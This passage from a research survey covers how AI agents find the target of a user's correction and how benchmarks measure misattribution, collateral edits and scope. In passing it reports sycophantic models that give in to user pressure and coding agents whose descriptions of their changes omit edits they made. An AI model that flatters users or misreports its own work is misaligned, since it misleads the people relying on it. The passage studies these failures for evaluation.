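When a correction in ordinary language looks false, the agent may have misread it. If the email had offered only 3 per cent off, "That's too much" would be an odd complaint about the discount. The manager might have misread the figure, but could equally be complaining about the email's length. An agent should consider other targets before deciding that the speaker is wrong.

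### When instructors correct themselves

Sometimes a correction applies to the speaker's own earlier instruction. If a person sends a robot to the Beta desk and then says "Actually, go to the Alpha desk", the robot has done nothing wrong. It should change direction without learning to avoid the Beta desk.

In *Do this instead*, Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022) built a robot system to detect self-corrections. It looks for phrases that often introduce them, such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean", and checks that the new sentence resembles the previous instruction. This check stops the robot from treating "Wait for me to give you the block" as a correction. When it does detect a correction, the robot replaces the part of the instruction that has the same type of meaning as the new phrase. After "Retrieve the block from the Alpha desk", the sentence "Actually, use the Beta desk" changes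 the location and keeps the block.

If the robot has already started, it may have to undo some of its work. In one demonstration, a robot had put a soda on a plate for one meal when the person asked for a different meal. The robot removed the soda before assembling the new meal. When a person corrects an instruction while teaching a new task, the robot does not store the mistaken step.

To compare the system with people, the researchers showed 30 participants pictures and written instructions, some with corrections, and asked them to click on what the instructor wanted. Of 1,080 choices, 997 matched the system's. Agreement was lowest, at 79 per cent, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead", where the listener has to decide whether to undo the first movement.

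The system does not handle mistaken corrections. It can also replace too little. If the Beta desk has a ball on it but no block, the person probably wants the ball, but the robot would still look for a block.

### Doubting too little or too much

An agent that believes every correction will learn falsehoods, and Mao and colleagues found that agents may save such falsehoods and rely on them later. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, with a message insisting that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 96.5 per cent, but GLM-5.3-Flash did so in only 46.5 per cent. Weaker models may have failed because they couldn't solve the problem, but the proprietary models also rejected 12.4 per cent of correct solutions to problems they had already solved.

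Making models more resistant to user pressure can also make them harder to correct. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls it stubbornness when a model keeps its answer despite being given information that supports another. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that deferred less to users also tended to use less information from a source described as reliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for reducing unjustified agreement often also made models less likely to change their answers when they had good reason to, possibly because both behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network.

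This trade-off may depend on how much a model can reason before it replies. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when models had no room to finish reasoning, giving in to users and correcting real mistakes looked like a single tendency to change the answer. With more room, they looked like separate tendencies, and models responded to pushback more often by correcting themselves than by giving in.

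All of these tests have a right answer to check against, whereas the manager sets the policy on the size of discounts. The assistant can reasonably doubt that the chairs were a week late, but should normally accept that a 30 per cent discount is too generous.

Even with factual claims, an agent should be slow to reject a correction just because it is confident in its own answer. On some measures, two of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested were more confident when they were wrong, so they might resist correction most strongly in those cases. The assistant can look up the delivery date, and if there is no record, it can ask the manager where "a week" came from before changing the email.

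## Measuring misattribution

When an assistant responds well to a correction, it has usually found the target and made a suitable change. When it responds badly, the result alone doesn't show which step failed. Suppose assistant A finds the target 70 per cent of the time and fixes it in 80 per cent of those cases, while assistant B finds it 95 per cent of the time but fixes it in only 59 per cent of those cases. If neither can succeed without finding the target, both succeed about 56 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.80 and 0.95 × 0.59), although A needs to get better at interpreting corrections and B at editing.

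Real models can differ in this way. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 72 open models revise code in response to 900 comments that programmers had made on other people's code. Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B reproduced the programmer's actual revision about equally often, in 46.4 and 46.6 per cent of cases. But on multiple-choice questions about which lines the comment referred to, Gemma was correct for 58.7 per cent of the comments and Qwen for 37.3 per cent.

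An agent can also succeed without using the correction. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a large model fixed the user's problem 89 per cent of the time with the feedback and 70 per cent without it. A small model did so 53 per cent of the time with the feedback and 26 per cent without it. A success rate therefore needs a baseline in which the agent tries again without seeing the correction.

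Companies sometimes report a weaker measure, the share of review comments marked as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment where this share was 73.8 per cent, but points out that a comment thread can be closed without the fault being fixed.

### Four measures

A fuller test would score four things separately.

| Measure | What it records | Example from the email |
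|---|---|---|
| Target identified | Whether the agent picks out the part the speaker meant | It names the 30 per cent discount |
| Requested change made | Whether that part changes as the speaker wanted | The discount falls to 10 per cent |
| Collateral change | What else changes | The explanation about the lorry disappears |
| Behaviour in and out of scope | Whether later behaviour changes where it should, and only there | Discounts shrink for two-day delays but not for lost orders |

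Collateral change should be measured alongside whether the assistant made the requested change. An assistant that responded to every complaint by shortening the email, cutting the discount and cooling the tone would often make the requested change without having worked out what the complaint referred to. Measuring collateral change would reveal this. But that measure alone would give a perfect score to an assistant that changed nothing. The model in *CROCODIL* (2026), which was trained to make smaller edits to code, sometimes returned the code untouched. *CROCODIL* therefore reports separate results for the cases where the model changed something.

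Researchers can measure collateral change by the size of an edit or by its effects. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) plants bugs in short functions, so the smallest repair is known and anything beyond it counts as excess. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, runs the edited program and compares the results of every part that the reviewer did not ask to change. To check this measure, Lamberti planted damage in 942 such parts. The measure detected all of the damage and flagged no correct repairs. Measuring size penalises harmless changes, such as renaming a variable. Comparing results avoids this problem but misses any change that doesn't alter the results, such as deleting a helpful comment.

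Measuring scope requires later cases where the correction applies and others where it does not, as in the test of C3PO, and somebody has to decide which are which. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each real correction should apply to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, for example, the correction should not apply to everyone. The model judged 47.9 per cent of the corrections to be general. A person who reviewed 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86.1 per cent of them.

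### Ways to isolate the target

Several test designs can separate finding the target from the rest of the task.

| Design | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Ask the agent to name the target | Identification, without the ability to make the fix |
| Label the words at fault by hand | Whether changes or penalties fall on the right words |
| Give the same correction in two situations where it means different things | Use of the situation |
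| Give different corrections to the same behaviour | Use of the speaker's words |
| Compare the original correction with one that names the target | The cost of leaving the target unstated |

The simplest design is to ask the agent what the correction refers to, and benchmarks for finding the faulty step in a log already use it. Lin and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order and counted it as correct only if the model was right every time, which made guessing almost useless. A question with four options required 24 correct answers. The best model at revising code, Llama-3.1-70B, failed at least one question about the comment in 49.0 per cent of the cases where its revision had exactly matched the programmer's. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the figure was 99.6 per cent.

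Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of these revisions, since the code was public. The strict scoring probably contributed too, because a small model would fail if it usually picked the right lines but its choice changed easily with the order of the options.

The prompt must not reveal the answer. In one condition of *GroundBench* (2026), which tests vision models on locating parts of objects, the prompt contained the correct position. The model copied it in all 50 examples and so appeared to locate the parts perfectly.

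Hand-labelled words allow a finer comparison, but benchmark designers should specify whether answers must match those words or only be reasonable choices. Text2Grad's reward model did much better when any reasonable choice was accepted.

Giving an agent different corrections to the same email can show whether it ignores their wording. Suppose an assistant writes an email offering a discount, and the manager replies "That's too long" in one copy of the conversation and "That's too generous" in another. If the assistant cuts the discount both times, it is relying on its prior. Giving the same correction in two different situations can show whether an agent has the opposite fault of reacting to a phrase in the same way regardless of what it has just done.

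### Scoring a paired test

Suppose researchers write 100 pairs of emails and follow each email with the complaint "That's too much". One email in each pair is 400 words long and offers a 5 per cent discount, while the other is short and offers 30 per cent. Several people have agreed that the complaint is about length in the long email and about the discount in the short one. The assistant sees each email and its complaint in a separate conversation and has to choose whether the complaint refers to length, discount or tone. The results below are invented.

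| | Short email right | Short email wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Long email right** | 58 pairs | 20 pairs |
| **Long email wrong** | 14 pairs | 8 pairs |

The assistant in the table identifies the target in 150 of 200 emails (78 long and 72 short), or 75 per cent. An assistant that always answered "discount" would get 50 per cent without reading the emails. Counting only the pairs in which both answers are right would lower that assistant's score to zero, and it lowers the score of the assistant in the table to 58 per cent.

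Random guessing among three options would get both right in 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 per cent of pairs. A common way to allow for this is

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives (0.58 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or about 0.53. A score of 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. However, an assistant might know that "too much" rarely refers to tone and guess between the other two. It would get a quarter of the pairs right, and against that baseline the adjusted score is 0.44. Researchers should report the stronger baseline. With only 100 pairs, the 58 per cent also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

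A fresh copy of the assistant then rewrites all 200 emails. Suppose it makes the requested change in 120 of the 150 cases where the first copy named the right target, and in 10 of the other 50. Its success rate is 65 per cent, but those last 10 successes may owe more to luck, or to rewriting everything, than to identifying the right target. In 30 of the failures, the assistant had apparently identified the target but still didn't make the change.

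Finally, the researchers repeat the test with corrections that name the target, such as "The discount is too big". If success rises from 65 to 85 per cent, leaving the target unstated lowered success by 20 percentage points. The failures in the remaining 15 per cent of trials can't be due to vague wording, though the assistant could still have misread a clear sentence. The explicit corrections must not add a remedy, such as "make it 10 per cent", or the comparison would also measure the effect of giving the assistant the answer.

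### Pointing at the wrong line

Lamberti ran a test close to this on statistical programs with known flaws. In one comparison, five open models received the reviewer's comments either as a plain list or with each faulty line quoted. On files of more than 100 lines, quoting the faulty lines raised the share of correct programs by 50.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 24.1 for Gemma 4. Adding only a line number changed no model's share by more than 17 points, probably because the prompt showed the program without line numbers.

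In another comparison, Lamberti kept the wording of each comment but attached it to the wrong line, usually in a neighbouring function. The comments often spelled out the right code, so Lamberti had expected the misplacement to do little harm.

| Model | Correct with the right line quoted | Correct with a line five lines below quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 93.6% | 0% |
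| Gemma 4 | 45.5% | 0% |

The models tended to edit the quoted line even when the comment plainly described something else. In 16 of the 23 runs where Qwen2.5-Coder produced a working program, it had also altered the results of a neighbouring function. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged a neighbouring function in 25 of 49 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 still got every program right, but its answers were nearly five times as long. Measuring only success would have missed this effect. The Claude results are less certain because Lamberti compared them with runs from three months earlier.

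The experiment shows that a model can give a pointer far more weight than the words that come with it, although the programs came from templates and real reviewers rarely attach a comment to an unrelated function. A model might similarly edit the wrong paragraph if a manager taps it while complaining about the discount.

### Corrections to database queries

Database queries are useful for this kind of test because researchers can compare a faulty query with the right one and see exactly which clause was wrong. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, used such queries to build SPLASH, a collection of 9,314 corrections. They had a program translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and kept its mistakes. Ten people, who didn't need to know SQL, read a plain-language explanation of each query and wrote a correction of up to about 15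 words. Others then paraphrased the corrections to add variety.

In one example, the question asked for all locations with "film" in their names, but the query returned their addresses. The correction was "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". In a sample of 200, 81.5 per cent of the corrections fully described how to fix the query and 13.5 per cent described part of the fix. The other 5 per cent only restated the question, mostly when the query was badly wrong.

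The best system in the original study produced the right query only about 25 per cent of the time. Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, improved on this with a model that turned each correction into a list of things to add to or remove from particular clauses. They also measured partial success by counting how many such edits a query still needed:

progress = average of (edits needed before − edits needed after) / edits needed before.

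A query that goes from four necessary edits to one has made 75 per cent progress, while one that goes from one to three has made −200 per cent, so a model scores very badly if it spoils a nearly correct query.

| System | Fully corrected | Fewer errors | More errors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 25.2% | 47.4% | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| NL-EDIT | 41.2% | 72.4% | 16.9% | 37.0% |

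A version of NL-EDIT that never saw the corrections still fixed 19.8 per cent of the queries, because the original program made predictable mistakes. Nearly half of NL-EDIT's success rate might therefore not come from interpreting the corrections.

Elgohary and colleagues also examined queries with a single error that NL-EDIT had failed to fix. In 29 per cent of these, it made the right edit but also added irrelevant ones (collateral change). In 15 per cent, the correction itself was wrong or didn't describe an edit. Most of the rest were failures of grounding. For example, when a person wrote "make sure that player are left handed", NL-EDIT added a condition on the players' date of birth instead of on their playing hand.

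These systems are far behind current models, but the data could still be used to test localisation, by scoring whether a system chooses the right clause as well as whether its final query is correct. The test would need mistakes from newer programs, though. NL-EDIT corrected 41 per cent of the errors made by the program behind SPLASH, but only 21 per cent of those made by a better one. The better program's faulty queries needed about as many edits, but they were more complex, and Elgohary and colleagues suspect that the complexity made the errors harder to find.

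### When the feedback is nearly complete

When an agent fails after a vague correction, the vagueness may be the cause. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. A model answered questions in areas such as maths and science. Whenever it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

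All the models Jiang and colleagues tested stopped improving before reaching the accuracy they should have achieved by using all the good feedback. On AIME, a hard maths competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 per cent below it. The researchers then had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Between 63 and 100 per cent of these, depending on the subject and version, involved clear, accurate feedback that the model had failed to use. On a sample, human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the classifications.

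Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", a category that combines two problems a test of misattribution needs to separate. A model counts as resistant if it takes a comment about step 3 to be about step 2, but also if it understands the comment and can't do the multiplication. They found that a model's initial confidence, its familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps explained little, and that different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried raised accuracy, which suggests that some failures came from repeating old answers. Researchers could find out how many were misreadings by asking a copy of the model which step each comment referred to.

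*Self-Refine* (2023), an earlier study, seems to show the opposite, with only 6 per cent of failures coming from good feedback carried out badly and most coming from bad feedback. But its models criticised their own work. When a stronger critic with the right answer removes most of the bad feedback, failures to use good feedback will make up a larger share of the remaining failures, even if they are no more common. Breakdowns of failures therefore can't be compared across studies without the overall failure rates.

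*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating finding a fault from fixing it. It gives models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten criteria. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer met every criterion. Its first attempts did so 29.5 per cent of the time.

| What the model received before revising | After one revision | After four revisions |
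|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| The criteria its answer had failed | 76.4% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain from the first revision came from learning what the answer should contain. Telling the model which criteria it had failed added only about 6 points, so it could usually work that out itself. The gap grew to 19 points after four revisions, partly because the list was updated each time. These results suggest that strong models can act on most clear feedback if they get several chances. They don't directly contradict Jiang and colleagues, since a checklist item often states what to add, while a model given a comment on a maths solution still has to redo the calculation.

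### Threats to validity

An agent may say that a correction refers to one behaviour and then change another. For example, the assistant could say that the manager objected to the discount and then shorten the email. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines a similar mismatch between coding agents' descriptions of their changes and the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that such descriptions generally fit the edits, but a description can fit the edits overall and still omit an unrequested change. Tests should therefore score the stated target and the actual change separately. Using one copy of the agent to name the target and another to make the change, as in the worked example, also helps because naming the target first might make an agent more likely to change the right thing.

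A benchmark in which a model writes all the corrections probably underestimates misattribution, because simulated users are easier for agents to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely as ambiguous or frustrated as real people, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

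With real corrections, the right answer may itself be uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared a person's judgements with an AI judge's on whether a revised answer had dealt with the feedback. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance in the same way as the paired score above. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback. This evidence is indirect, because neither the person nor the judge had to name a target. The sample of real feedback was also small, with only 63 usable examples. But people in Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' block-moving task also chose the wrong block after a quarter of the corrections, so expecting a perfect score may not be realistic.

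One remedy is to keep the annotators' disagreement in the data. Suppose six of ten annotators think "That's too much" refers to the discount and four think it refers to length. The benchmark could give an agent 0.6 points for choosing the discount and 0.4 for choosing length. Two annotators picked at random would agree only 47 per cent of the time, so an agent that scored 0.6 would be doing well. Asking the original speaker would be better, if the speaker is available and remembers.

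Some corrections have no single target. The manager may find the email too long, too generous and too apologetic at once. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023) found that SPLASH's corrections were often noisy or inaccurate when an entire subquery, a query nested inside another, was missing or wrong. One such correction was just "don't repeat". The researchers removed these cases, including 652 from the training data. That is reasonable for training a model, but a benchmark without them would not test how an agent handles a correction with several targets or no identifiable one. A benchmark could keep these cases and accept "several" or "unclear" as a right answer, or give credit to an agent that asks a good question.
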